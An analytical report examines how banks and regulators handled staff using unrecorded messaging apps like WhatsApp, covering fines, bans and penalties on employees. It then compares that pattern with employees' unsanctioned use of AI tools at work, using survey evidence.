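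The record 66% may not be directly comparable with the earlier peak of 59%. The 59% was the share of firms that banned WhatsApp, WeChat and similar apps, according to FF News' *Channel Bans for Business Communication Deemed Ineffective at Mitigating Off-channel Communications Risks* (2023). The 66% is the share that banned at least one channel, and only 34% banned WhatsApp, according to Global Relay (2026). If the answers can still be compared, more firms now ban at least one channel, but fewer ban WhatsApp, the app that caused most of the trouble.

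Respondents have also become more confident in bans. In 2026, 58% considered them effective, up from 48% a year earlier and roughly 15% in 2023. Bankers' behaviour probably did not change enough in three years to explain this rise, so much of it may come from differences in the questions or in who answered them. Global Relay had no obvious reason to exaggerate the 2026 result, since it would presumably prefer customers to permit channels and pay to archive them.

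BriefGlance's *The Compliance Paradox* (2026), an article based on the same survey, reports that the share of North American firms with bans rose from 39% to 67% in a year, while 52% of firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa permitted channels and recorded them. The survey covered only firms' policies and opinions, not how many messages went unrecorded, so it can't show which approach worked better. Sampling phones in both regions would allow a useful comparison.

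A bank can also combine bans with approved alternatives. One that offers recorded WhatsApp and bans WeChat would count among the 66%. Banning an app inconveniences staff much less when they have an equally convenient substitute. Surveys that group bans with and without such a substitute can't show which policy works.

### How good is the evidence for each design?

Automatic retention has the best evidence behind it. Two federal judges examined what happened when Google let its staff choose whether to retain messages, and Google abandoned the practice. But this evidence is about messages on a system the company already controlled, so it doesn't show how a bank can get its staff to use such a system.

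Qatalyst is the best test of the phone designs. It had recorded texting and compulsory work phones, but some staff still used unapproved channels. These tools may still have prevented many violations, since nobody knows how often staff would have texted outside approved channels without them. The case also modestly supports having staff hand messages in, because they seem to have forwarded most of the texts they received on their personal phones.

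The case for recorded WhatsApp, searches for channel hopping and comparisons of app use rests on reasoning and on their adoption by some banks. The FCA surveyed what banks were doing but did not measure the results. Ashurst, a law firm, concluded from the continuing breaches in the review that technical controls are not enough without enforcement and a change in culture. This is a fair reading, but breaches could also still be appearing because the controls are new or because banks have become better at finding them.

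A bank could test whether recorded WhatsApp works by checking a sample of staff phones, as SEC staff did. It could give the tool to half of its desks, chosen at random, wait six months, and then collect business messages from the phones of a sample of staff on every desk. If the desks with the tool had far fewer unrecorded messages, it would have been worth its cost. The sample would have to include senior staff, because they committed many of the known breaches.

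## Which penalties and rewards changed behaviour?

A bank can buy a good recording system and still lose messages if its staff have no reason to use it. Regulators tried to give them one by fining the banks. But, as in the cost-benefit model, a fine changes bankers' behaviour only if the bank passes some of the penalty on to them.

### Fines on firms

The fines were very large for recordkeeping offences but small relative to the revenue of many of the firms that paid them. The table compares four of the fines with revenue from the firms' annual results, using 2024 revenue for the two firms that settled in January 2025.

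| Firm and year of settlement | Penalty | Annual revenue | Time needed to earn the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2021 (SEC and CFTC) | $200 million | about $122 billion | 14 hours |
| Moelis, 2023 | $10 million | about $855 million | 4 days |
| Charles Schwab, 2025 | $10 million | about $19.6 billion | 4.5 hours |
| PJT Partners, 2025 | $600,000 | about $1.5 billion | 3.5 hours |

JPMorgan made a profit of about $48 billion in 2021, so its fine equalled only about a day and a half of profit. A Schwab spokesperson reasonably called its $10 million settlement "immaterial", according to Tiger Brokers' *SEC Reaches $63M Settlement With 12 Firms Over Recordkeeping Charges*. Moelis, an investment bank that mainly advises on deals, paid the same amount, although its revenue was less than a twentieth of Schwab's.

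Firms also could not work out how keeping more messages would have reduced their fines, because the SEC published no formula. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* argues that the violations belonged in the lowest legal tier, where the maximum was $111,614 per violation. At that rate, the penalties in a sample of 16 settlements, from $10 million to $125 million, would imply about 90 to 1,100 violations each, though the SEC never said it had counted them this way.

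The American Securities Association, which lobbies for brokerages, sued the SEC in 2024 for records on the WhatsApp fines. A federal judge ordered the SEC to release parts of about 52 spreadsheets showing the penalties and the data behind them, according to Financial Planning's *Judge orders SEC to release data behind $2B in WhatsApp fines*. The two sides settled in May 2026, according to Mealey's' *SEC, ASA Settle FOIA Suit Over Broker-Dealer Investigations* (2026). It is unclear whether the spreadsheets have become public.

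Firms now have less to fear from the SEC. The SEC (2026) reports obtaining $343 million in civil penalties for all offences in fiscal year 2026, less than it had collected from the August 2024 messaging settlements alone. FINRA still fines brokers, but far smaller amounts. It fined one firm $500,000 for recordkeeping breaches in July 2025, Global Relay reports, and another $600,000 in March 2026 for allegedly failing to supervise staff who used unapproved apps. That same week, FINRA's chief executive said that such a case would indicate a "real breakdown" in oversight, according to *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealer $600K For Off-Channel Violations* (Jarvis, 2026). If FINRA applies that standard, a firm with a few stray texts has little to fear.

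### Consultants, audits and closer supervision

The SEC's earlier settlements also came with undertakings. *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, by FINRA's chief executive, Cook, and its head of member supervision, Ruppert, describes those that applied to 77 FINRA member firms. Each firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on electronic messages, adopt the consultant's recommendations, and have the consultant assess its progress a year later. Its internal auditors did a separate check, and the firm had to tell the SEC when it disciplined employees over off-channel messages.

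Each firm also had to reapply for FINRA membership, as Apex did, and follow a plan of closer supervision. FINRA usually handled fewer than five applications a year arising from SEC settlements with ordered undertakings, so it wrote a standard plan with a time limit for the messaging cases. The consultant's work and the discipline reports lasted two years, and FINRA's closer supervision lasted six, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025).

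In 2025, sixteen firms asked the SEC to soften their orders by dropping the consultant, the discipline reports and FINRA's supervision, according to Simpson Thacher. They did not ask for any of their money back, perhaps because they thought a refund was hopeless. But they paid lawyers to fight these undertakings, which suggests that years of outside scrutiny were a burden even for firms that could easily afford the fine.

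The discipline reports were the undertaking most likely to affect an individual banker, because a firm that found violations but reported no discipline would probably have had to explain why. In the January 2025 settlements, the SEC generally dropped the requirements for both these reports and an outside consultant. FINRA then decided to bring firms that had settled earlier closer to those terms. Cook and Ruppert wrote that FINRA would reduce the supervision plans to requiring firms to complete their SEC undertakings and certify that they had. They cited fairness and the remedial work FINRA had already seen, but gave no figures on whether staff were sending fewer unrecorded messages.

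### Credit for self-reporting

PJT Partners, an investment bank that had reported itself, paid a $600,000 penalty in January 2025. The other seven penalties the SEC announced that day ranged from $4 million to $12 million. PJT's violations do not sound much milder than the other firms'. The SEC's order, quoted in NYU Law's *PJT Partners LP*, describes failures by "employees across the firm, including at senior levels". PJT had investigated these failures itself before reporting them, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*.

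Comparing PJT's fine directly with those of the rest of the group exaggerates its discount, because firms such as Schwab and Blackstone are much larger. PJT paid only slightly less than Schwab relative to revenue. Moelis is a fairer comparison because its business is similar. It had less revenue than PJT, did not report itself, and paid nearly 17 times as much. That suggests a large discount, although two firms are too few to measure it. Moelis may have had more missing messages, and the SEC may have become more lenient in the 17 months between the cases.

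Other firms that reported themselves received very different amounts of credit. HSBC and Scotia Capital paid a combined $22.5 million in May 2023, while Qatalyst and Atom paid nothing in September 2024. Seward & Kissel (2024) note that two other firms that settled that month received reduced penalties. A firm's lawyers could therefore promise that self-reporting would help, but they could not say how much.

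Whether a firm reports itself depends less on the size of the discount than on the chance of being caught. Suppose a firm expects to pay $10 million if the SEC finds its missing messages and $600,000 if it reports them. Leaving aside legal costs, reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 6%. In 2023, the SEC was asking one firm after another for messages from staff phones, and many firms would have put the chance of discovery well above 6%. Few would today, so the same discount now gives a firm little reason to report itself.

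### Pay cuts, dismissals and suspensions

Morgan Stanley passed some of the cost of its $200 million in fines on to the employees who had sent the messages. Global Relay's *Morgan Stanley hits bankers with $1mn penalties for messaging breaches*, a copy of a Financial Times report, describes a points system based on the number of messages sent, the banker's seniority, and whether the bank had already issued a warning. The penalties ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million. The bank took the money from earlier bonuses or planned to deduct it from future pay, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Morgan Stanley Fines Some Staff $1M Over Messaging Breaches* (2023). Free Malaysia Today's *Morgan Stanley penalises employees up to US$1mil for WhatsApp breaches* (2023) cites two sources for the penalties and one for the factors that determined their size. The bank declined to comment.

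A points system can make each additional message cost its sender money, unlike a fine taken out of the whole bonus pool. But Morgan Stanley applied the penalties after the regulators had finished, to messages already sent. The penalties could deter later messages only if bankers believed the bank would keep counting them without a regulator asking it to.

Morgan Stanley fired two top executives in 2020 for discussing work on WhatsApp, according to Inquirer Business' *Morgan Stanley hit employees with up to $1M in penalties*. The dismissals may have frightened some bankers into stopping, but they did not end the practice. In the SEC's September 2022 settlements, the bank was among the firms that admitted their staff had routinely texted about business until September 2021.

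FINRA can fine, suspend or bar individual brokers, and its recent cases suggest that it punishes concealment more severely than the messages themselves. *$10,000 fine continues FINRA's off-channel communications crackdown* (Fallah, 2025) reports that a former B. Riley broker who had used personal email for business was fined $10,000 and suspended for 45 days. Eyan Townsend, formerly of Wells Fargo, received the same fine but a one-year suspension. He had texted a colleague about business, denied it to the bank's investigators, deleted the messages and asked her to delete hers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Wells Fargo Rep Deleted Texts, Impeded Investigation* (2025).

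The consequences for Townsend's career were probably worse than the fine. Wells Fargo dismissed him in May 2024. He joined another brokerage in July, and that firm let him resign in December after learning that he had misled Wells Fargo. FINRA barred a third broker, Jay Zornes, after he refused to give it documents or testimony about his use of unapproved email and text accounts with clients, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Cambridge Advisor Barred Over Off-Channel Communications Probe* (2026).

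These penalties give a broker who is already under investigation good reason to tell the truth. They do less to discourage hiding messages before an investigation starts, because FINRA never opens a case against a broker who successfully deletes a thread.

### Senior managers

Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks in Britain since 2016, each senior executive has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive in charge of recordkeeping therefore has a personal reason to ask how many WhatsApp messages the bank is missing.

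In its 2025 review, the FCA reminded banks of this and suggested they ask whether accountable executives receive the right information and whether senior managers act promptly when patterns of non-compliance emerge. At the large banks with the weakest internal reports, oversight committees received breach counts with little context, so they could react to a trend but not analyse its causes. The FCA did not report penalising any senior manager over messaging, and its review does not show whether the threat of personal liability changed any executive's behaviour.

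In the US, the SEC's announcements of its messaging settlements list charges against firms and almost never against people, even though senior staff had often broken the rules. The SEC's new leadership favours charging individuals, which its chair, Paul Atkins, said promotes stronger deterrence. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about two-thirds of that year's standalone cases included an individual, as did nearly nine in ten of those filed after the change of leadership.

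That argument fits the messaging cases well, because the bankers chose which app to use. But the SEC has adopted it while losing interest in cases about missing messages alone. A managing director who texts clients about ordinary business probably faces less risk from the SEC now than in 2023, though the risk may be greater for one who does so while selling a sham investment, as the SEC alleges happened at Arete.

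### Companies outside finance

Most companies have no general duty to keep their staff's messages, so a regulator can't fine them simply for having none. But when the US Justice Department investigates a company for a crime such as bribery, it considers the quality of the company's compliance programme in deciding whether to prosecute and on what terms. In 2023 Carlton Fields' *SEC and CFTC Fines for Texting Augur Billions More from DOJ* reported that under new policies the department disapproved of unpreserved texts and disappearing messages on personal devices. The paper predicted penalties like those on Wall Street.

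The department's guidance, as revised in March 2023, tells prosecutors to ask which messaging apps a company permits, whether it can preserve business messages on personal phones, and whether it disciplines people who ignore the policy. The September 2024 revision kept these questions. They concern the company's general conduct, so one missing message need not count against a company that enforces a sensible policy.

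In March 2023 the department also began a pilot programme on pay. A company settling a criminal case could subtract from its fine any pay it recovered from the employees responsible, and keep the recovered money too. Recovering $1 million in bonuses would therefore leave the company $2 million better off, before legal costs. The SEC had no such arrangement in its messaging cases. If it had, Morgan Stanley's deductions from staff pay could have reduced its fine, and other banks would have had a reason to make similar deductions. The pilot was due to end in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has extended it.

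### What the FCA counted

The best public figures on breaches after the main American fines come from the FCA's August 2025 review. Eleven wholesale banks, which serve companies and investors rather than ordinary savers, gave the FCA those figures.

Three banks accounted for 131 of the 178 policy breaches reported over 12 months, or about 44 each. Five others had about nine each, and the remaining three reported none. People at every level of seniority had broken the policies, and 41% of the breaches involved a director or someone more senior. (The FCA left people without a defined grade, such as contractors, out of that percentage.)

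These numbers are hard to interpret because a bank can report only the breaches it finds. Suppose one bank detects a quarter of its staff's 200 off-channel conversations in a year and reports 50 breaches. A second bank detects only 1% of its staff's 1,000 conversations and reports ten. The second bank reports a fifth as many breaches, although its staff had five times as many off-channel conversations. The FCA gave a similar warning, and it could not correct for differences in detection rates because it did not inspect any phones.

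The count also mixes serious and trivial cases, and the review does not report how many of the 178 broke FCA rules. It doesn't name the banks either, so readers can't compare those that had paid American fines with those that had not.

The FCA also asked banks how they might punish breaches. The penalties ranged from policy reminders and refresher training to caution letters, formal warnings and negative marks in performance reviews. For serious cases, some banks listed capped performance grades, smaller bonuses, a temporary block on promotion, or dismissal with a note in the person's references. The FCA found no evidence that banks had used the most severe of these. It did not publish how many people received each of the milder ones. Those figures would have allowed a rough comparison between banks that cut bonuses and banks that sent reminders.

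All eleven banks had improved their processes, which is evidence that they responded to pressure, though not necessarily to fines. The FCA told them to work on staff behaviour as well as detection.

### Did the fines work?

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures off-channel messages before and after the fines, or compares fined firms with similar firms that were not fined. The Law360 opinion article *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the SEC's campaign increased firms' compliance efforts. This is very likely true, since dozens of firms hired consultants under SEC orders. But a firm can spend heavily on compliance without stopping its managing directors from sending off-channel messages.

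Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether fines changed behaviour. At Qatalyst, breaches continued after the JPMorgan settlement. Townsend's texts at Wells Fargo date from September 2023 to January 2024, starting the month after regulators fined his employer's group $200 million for the same kind of conduct. But Wells Fargo started investigating him in January 2024 and dismissed him four months later, whereas JPMorgan's supervisors had once broken the ban openly. The fine may have made Wells Fargo more willing to punish its staff, which would eventually change their behaviour too, but one dismissal is not enough to tell.

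A proper test of whether behaviour changed would examine the messages on staff phones, because the number of detected breaches also depends on how they are detected. The SEC could use the messages it has already collected from samples of staff at firms such as Goldman as a baseline. If it collected messages again from people in the same jobs, using the same definition of a business message, it could see whether the number per person had fallen.

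A fall in unrecorded messages would still not prove that the fines caused it, since banks were also buying better texting tools during these years. Comparing firms that settled in 2022 with firms that did not settle until 2024 would help separate the two effects. Suppose that between 2021 and 2023 the average banker at firms fined in 2022 went from 40 unrecorded business messages a month to 15, while the average at similar firms that had not yet settled went from 40 to 25. Both groups had access to the new tools and read about the fines in the news, so the extra drop of ten messages would be a reasonable estimate of what being fined added. It would understate the campaign's total effect, because fear of a fine probably explains part of the drop at the other firms.

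Researchers would also need to know what each firm did to its staff. If unrecorded messages fell sharply only where banks cut pay, the cuts probably mattered more than the fines. Researchers would also have to allow for deletion, since a banker whose phone shows no unrecorded messages may have followed the rules or deleted them. Comparing the phone with those of clients and colleagues would reveal some of the deleted messages.

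Some useful evidence may already exist. Consultants reviewed the firms under SEC orders and had to assess them again a year later, and Cook and Ruppert say that FINRA has examined some firms and read consultants' reports. The consultants judged policies and systems and may not have counted messages, but a regulator could still publish an anonymised summary of what changed between the two assessments. Banks could also check whether traffic on their approved apps jumped after a fine or a round of pay cuts, which should have happened if conversations moved there.

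### Concealment, disclosure and bans

Penalties can also make bankers hide their messages better. Traders at Bank of America and Nomura were already deleting messages before the first big fines, but a points system like Morgan Stanley's could encourage the habit. If the bank counts the messages on a banker's phone, someone who erased 900 out of 1,000 may lose less pay than a colleague who erased none. A bank can reduce this problem by checking the phones of the people the banker messaged and by punishing deletion more harshly than texting, as FINRA appears to do.

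Penalties can also discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes. If a client texts a banker's personal number and the banker replies before remembering the rule, handing in the messages gives the bank its record but also gives the compliance department proof of a breach. A banker who expects to lose part of a bonus for it may say nothing, particularly if the bank would not otherwise find out.

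Some banks in the FCA's review had made self-disclosure easier and encouraged it in training. The FCA did not separate breaches that staff disclosed from those that the bank discovered, so we can't tell whether this worked. Banks could reduce penalties for employees who report themselves, as the SEC did for firms. For example, they could impose no penalty for a message handed in within a few days and cut pay for one that the bank finds later. They would need to limit repeat offences, or a banker could keep using WhatsApp and avoid any penalty by handing in the messages every few days.

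Fines also encouraged banks to ban apps outright, as most had done by July 2023, according to *Clients versus compliance*. A ban puts little burden on the bank and gives it a policy to show regulators, but it inconveniences bankers and their clients. It also makes bankers less likely to disclose their messages, because a banker who replies to a client on a banned app has broken the rules and has a reason to delete the thread. At a bank that records WhatsApp, the client's message would be an ordinary business record.

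## Does unsanctioned AI use follow the same pattern?

In July 2025 Debevoise warned that firms were about to make the same mistake with AI that many had made with texting. Its main example was software that records, transcribes and summarises meetings. Many firms had banned it, and Debevoise accepted that they had good reasons. The summaries can be wrong, people in the meeting may not have consented, and in a lawsuit the firm may have to search everything the software has produced. But an employee who finds the software useful can run it on a personal phone, leaving a transcript of a client meeting where the firm can't find or supervise it.

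Debevoise thinks it was reasonable to keep generative AI from most employees in 2023, when its benefits were still speculative. By 2025 the tools were much better, and anyone with a phone could use one. In the cost-benefit model of the banker's choice, breaking the rule now brought more benefit and took less effort, while a firm with a blanket ban had no approved tool to offer instead.

This argument rests on the messaging cases, but it can be tested. If staff use AI for the same reasons that bankers used WhatsApp, five things should be true:

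- Staff keep using AI tools after their employer bans them.
- They use unapproved tools less once they have a good approved one.
- Senior staff break the rules too.
- Training alone changes little, just as annual training did not end off-channel messaging at Qatalyst.
- Staff conceal what they are doing.

### How common is unsanctioned AI use?

Published estimates of unsanctioned AI use range from about a fifth of employees to three-quarters, and many come from companies with something to sell. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the IT department's control.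 Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey by the news site Cybernews of more than 1,000 US employees, 59% of whom used AI tools their companies had not formally approved. The highest figure comes from a May 2026 survey by the careers website Resume Now, in which 76% of 1,020 respondents had used AI tools for work that they had sourced themselves, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

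The two highest figures are hard to believe as estimates for the whole workforce. Only half of the 23,717 US employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 had used AI in their jobs at all over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Unapproved use can't be more common than all use, so Cybernews and Resume Now probably surveyed an unusually high number of people who work at computers. Resume Now's figure also includes tools that an employer might not mind. An employee who uses a free chatbot at a firm with no policy is using a personally sourced tool but isn't breaking a rule.

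The most useful survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG sells advice on managing AI, but the university led the study, and the report gives the wording of its questions. The survey covered 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025) and included more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page).

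The survey asked employees who used AI how often they had done so "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Some 44% had done so at least once, with 13% answering "rarely" and 31% doing so at least sometimes. Since 27% of employees never used AI at work, this means about a third of all employees had broken an AI policy, and a little under a quarter did so at least sometimes. This is close to Lenovo's range. The two surveys measured slightly different things, though, because an employee who puts forbidden data into an approved tool breaks a policy without using an unapproved tool.

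The Melbourne report also found that 70% of AI users used free public tools for work, while 42% used tools from their employer. The 70% doesn't measure unsanctioned use either, because some employers allow free tools and many have no policy.

#### Why logs give different figures

A company can also check activity on its computers instead of asking its staff. Harmonic Security, which sells security software, analysed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and found that employees used personal accounts for work tasks 64.5% of the time, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026). It is unclear whether this means that 64.5% of all work with AI took place on personal accounts or that 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts was work. The first would be much more serious for employers.

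Even a well-defined log figure would differ from a survey figure, because surveys usually count people and logs usually count sessions or minutes. Suppose that in a firm of 100 people, 40 each use a personal chatbot account for work twice a month, and 20 each use the firm's enterprise tool ten times a day. In a survey, 40% of staff would report using personal accounts. A log covering a month of 20 working days would contain 80 personal sessions and 4,000 enterprise ones, so personal accounts would make up about 2% of sessions. Both figures would be correct, but the survey better shows how many people need a different tool or a reminder, while the log better shows how much work passes through personal accounts.

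Each method also misses some use. Employees may not admit to breaking a rule, even anonymously, and may not know whether a tool is approved. Logs cover only the systems the firm monitors. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that monitoring a corporate network misses laptops used outside it and AI models that run entirely on a laptop. It also misses a banker who photographs a document with a personal phone and uploads the picture to a chatbot.

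### Use under a ban

The best evidence on bans comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including financial advisers, lawyers and software developers. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations, and about 22% of those invited completed the survey. Among workers of the same occupation and sex, and of similar age and experience, the share who had used a chatbot at work was about a third of the usual rate where the employer prohibited it. Since about 60% of all respondents had used one, that suggests roughly 20% under a ban.

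This supports Debevoise's claim that staff use AI despite bans, but it also suggests that bans work better than one would expect from the messaging cases. Everyone the SEC sampled at Goldman had broken the texting ban, although all of them were senior. The Danish figure may even overstate disobedience, because the survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, and some may have done so before the ban. But firms may be more likely to ban chatbots where staff have less use for them, which would make bans look more effective than they are.

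The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey seems to show the opposite. Among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% reported conduct that broke policies, such as uploading company information to a public tool. The figure was 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was none. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

The percentages don't establish that, because they leave out everyone who obeyed the ban by not using AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees use AI at a firm with a guiding policy, but only 20 of 100 do at a firm with a ban. Applying the survey's percentages, about 34 people break the rules at the first firm and about 13 at the second. The firm with the ban would have fewer than half as many rule-breakers, even though a higher percentage of its AI users break the rules. A policy that forbids all AI use is also easier to break than one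 that allows some, and employees at a firm without a policy have none to break.

Another answer in the same survey suggests that some people do obey. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% said this was because the tools were not approved or allowed. The employees who gave this reason make up only about 4% of all employees, but only about 6% of employees in the survey worked under a ban.

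Interviews help explain why others carry on. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) studies blind and partially sighted software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly. They sometimes felt they had little choice, since finding a colleague's chat message during a meeting can take a series of keystrokes while everyone waits. These people gain more from AI than most employees do, so they are probably more likely than average to break a ban, as the cost-benefit model predicts.

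The Danish estimate may be out of date because AI tools have become far more capable since late 2024. That raises the benefit of using them, so a ban that deterred two-thirds of likely users then might deter fewer now. Only about 6% of the Danish workers faced a ban, but restrictions are more common in finance. A third of the 262 financial firms surveyed by Smarsh, which sells archiving, expected to keep restricting generative AI in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *How are financial services firms adapting to communications, AI challenges?* (2024).

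### Approved tools

Employers' own tools increase the use of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later analysis of the same Danish survey, compared different kinds of employer support.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used AI chatbots at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
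| All three | 93% |

These figures cover all use, so they can't show whether people gave up their personal accounts. But 41% of workers had tried chatbots even without a tool, training or encouragement, so a firm that provides none of these can't assume its staff aren't using chatbots.

The Danish data offer weak evidence that approved tools replace some personal AI use, though far from all of it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 84% of people who used Google's Gemini daily also used ChatGPT daily, whereas only 39% of daily Microsoft Copilot users also used ChatGPT. Employers often supply Copilot with their other Microsoft software, so its users are more likely to have an approved tool. But the ChatGPT accounts might also have come from the employer, and people who choose Gemini for themselves may simply enjoy trying chatbots.

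Personal use continues at firms that have bought AI subscriptions. Fortune (2025) reports an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 30% of companies had both, which is at least three-quarters of those with subscriptions. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, a small base for such percentages. It also counted companies rather than people, so a company where three people use a personal account counts the same as one where everyone does.

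One reason employees use unsanctioned AI may be that the approved tool is bad. In the Cybernews survey, company-approved tools commonly fell short of what employees needed, according to Journal of Accountancy. Banks had a similar problem with clumsy recorded channels. An employee who has a better model at home will notice if the company's version is a year old, can't open spreadsheets or refuses half their requests.

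Employees' attitudes also fit Debevoise's argument. In a survey by BlackFog, a security vendor, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had not provided an approved option, according to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026). Providing one would remove that justification, but the survey did not measure whether employees' behaviour changed afterwards.

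An AI provider could help answer the question. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, and reports rapid growth through March 2026, both from new companies and from heavier use at existing ones. Those records cover only what employees do on the company's account. To find out whether enterprise accounts replace consumer ones, researchers would also need to know how much the same employees used personal accounts for work before and after their employer signed up.

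### Senior staff

In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 59% of all respondents. The sample of about 1,000 employees probably included few executives, and the 59% figure itself looks too high, so the 93% suggests only that senior people are no more likely than other employees to follow the rules.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey supports this with a much larger sample. In it, 62% of managers reported inappropriate or complacent use of AI, a broad category that includes failing to check its output, compared with 54% or 55% in each of the other occupational groups. Managers' more frequent use of AI may explain the gap. After allowing for frequency of use, the researchers did not list managers among the groups that misused AI more, but they did list high earners. Of the high earners, 70% reported such use, and they were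 also more likely than other groups to break AI policies. However, income explained only about 3% of the variation between employees. The report suggests that some of these people may think their seniority or knowledge entitles them to decide for themselves how to use AI.

Some managers also ignore their staff's unsanctioned AI use. One participant in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, who occasionally supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to it a few times. This person planned to keep doing so as long as the staff seemed responsible and their work improved.

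Yet a boss who breaks the rules probably has less direct influence over AI use than over messaging. Traders on Bank of America's swaps desk had to join their boss's Signal chat if they wanted quick approval for a trade, but a boss's use of ChatGPT doesn't require employees to use it too. A manager can still encourage AI use by example, or by setting deadlines that only someone using AI could meet. In the Melbourne survey, employees under more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This resembles Posey and Shoss's finding that remote workers broke security rules more often on stressful days.

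### Training

In the Melbourne survey, 63% of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use of AI, compared with 46% of those without training. Again, a small difference remained after allowing for how often people used AI.

The survey doesn't show that training causes misuse, because it counted university courses and informal learning outside work as training, and people who seek these out are probably keener on AI to begin with. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI, for example by checking its output; 53% did so regularly, compared with 40% of the untrained. The Danish results are similar in that training increased use. A course on writing good prompts teaches people to get more out of AI, but there is no reason it should stop them using the wrong account.

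None of these surveys tested training in the rules separately, but it could help people who don't know what their employer allows. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Bankers had less excuse, because their firms had told them repeatedly not to text clients. A short, clear list of approved tools might therefore do more to reduce unsanctioned AI use than another reminder about WhatsApp would have done to reduce texting at Goldman. It would not help with people who know the rule and have decided it's not worth following.

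### Concealment

There is strong evidence that people conceal their use of AI at work. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing it, 42% of them at least sometimes. But the question didn't distinguish between approved and unapproved tools, and much of this secrecy has nothing to do with breaking rules.

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, found that people learning to use generative AI at work hid their use because of stigma. One participant said older colleagues looked down on AI and would ask why she didn't do the work manually, so it was "best not to agitate them". In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), willingness to disclose AI use depended on the audience. Some respondents would tell colleagues but not clients, and some worried that others would discount their own contribution. But one lecturer would not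 tell AI-loving colleagues about a failed AI experiment.

JPMorgan's bankers, by contrast, texted openly in front of their supervisors. They had no reason to be embarrassed, because a client doesn't think less of a banker for answering on WhatsApp. Employees may therefore be more likely to hide their use of AI than bankers were to hide their messaging. Employers may also find this harder to stop, because approving a tool removes the fear of punishment but not the fear of looking lazy. Some employees might even prefer a personal account because their manager can't read it, particularly for questions they think they should be able to answer themselves.

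### How AI use differs from texting

The predictions hold up fairly well, but a firm that copied its WhatsApp policy for AI would have problems, because unsanctioned AI use differs from unrecorded messaging in several ways.

#### Nobody insists on the channel

Unsanctioned AI use is an easier problem than unrecorded messaging because a banker can switch chatbots without the client's cooperation, whereas a client can refuse to install a bank's approved messaging app. If the enterprise tool is as good and as quick as the consumer one, the banker loses nothing by switching. Meetings are a partial exception, since a client may bring their own AI notetaker to a video call and the bank can't control that transcript.

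Unsanctioned AI use is harder to detect, however, because no second person takes part. CFTC investigators learned of JPMorgan's texts from a third party's records. When a banker asks a chatbot to assess a bond, no broker or client has a record of the conversation.

#### The provider has a log

A WhatsApp conversation may survive only on the phones of the people in it, but an AI provider generally has to receive and process what the user types, and it usually stores the conversation in the user's account. Chatterji and colleagues used such records to classify millions of ChatGPT Enterprise messages by task. When an employee uses a consumer tool, however, the log is in the employee's own account, and the employee may be able to delete it.

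The AI provider's log makes lost evidence somewhat easier to recover in principle, but it also creates a confidentiality problem. If a banker has pasted in a client's portfolio, the log holds a copy of it at a company with which the bank may have no contract. A more complete log puts more confidential information outside the bank.

#### The main harm may not be a missing record

Regulators fined banks because messages were missing from their records, and a recorded version of WhatsApp largely solves that problem. With AI, the worst damage may come from data that leaves the firm or from a mistake that nobody checks. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Archiving those prompts would have helped Samsung work out what had leaked, but would not have recovered the code.

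In the Melbourne survey, 48% of AI users had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool at least once. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. An enterprise tool with a suitable contract reduces the risk from uploads, but it does little about unchecked output or mistakes, because an approved chatbot can also be wrong. This makes the AI problem harder than the messaging one, since staff who use only recorded tools can still send a client the wrong price.

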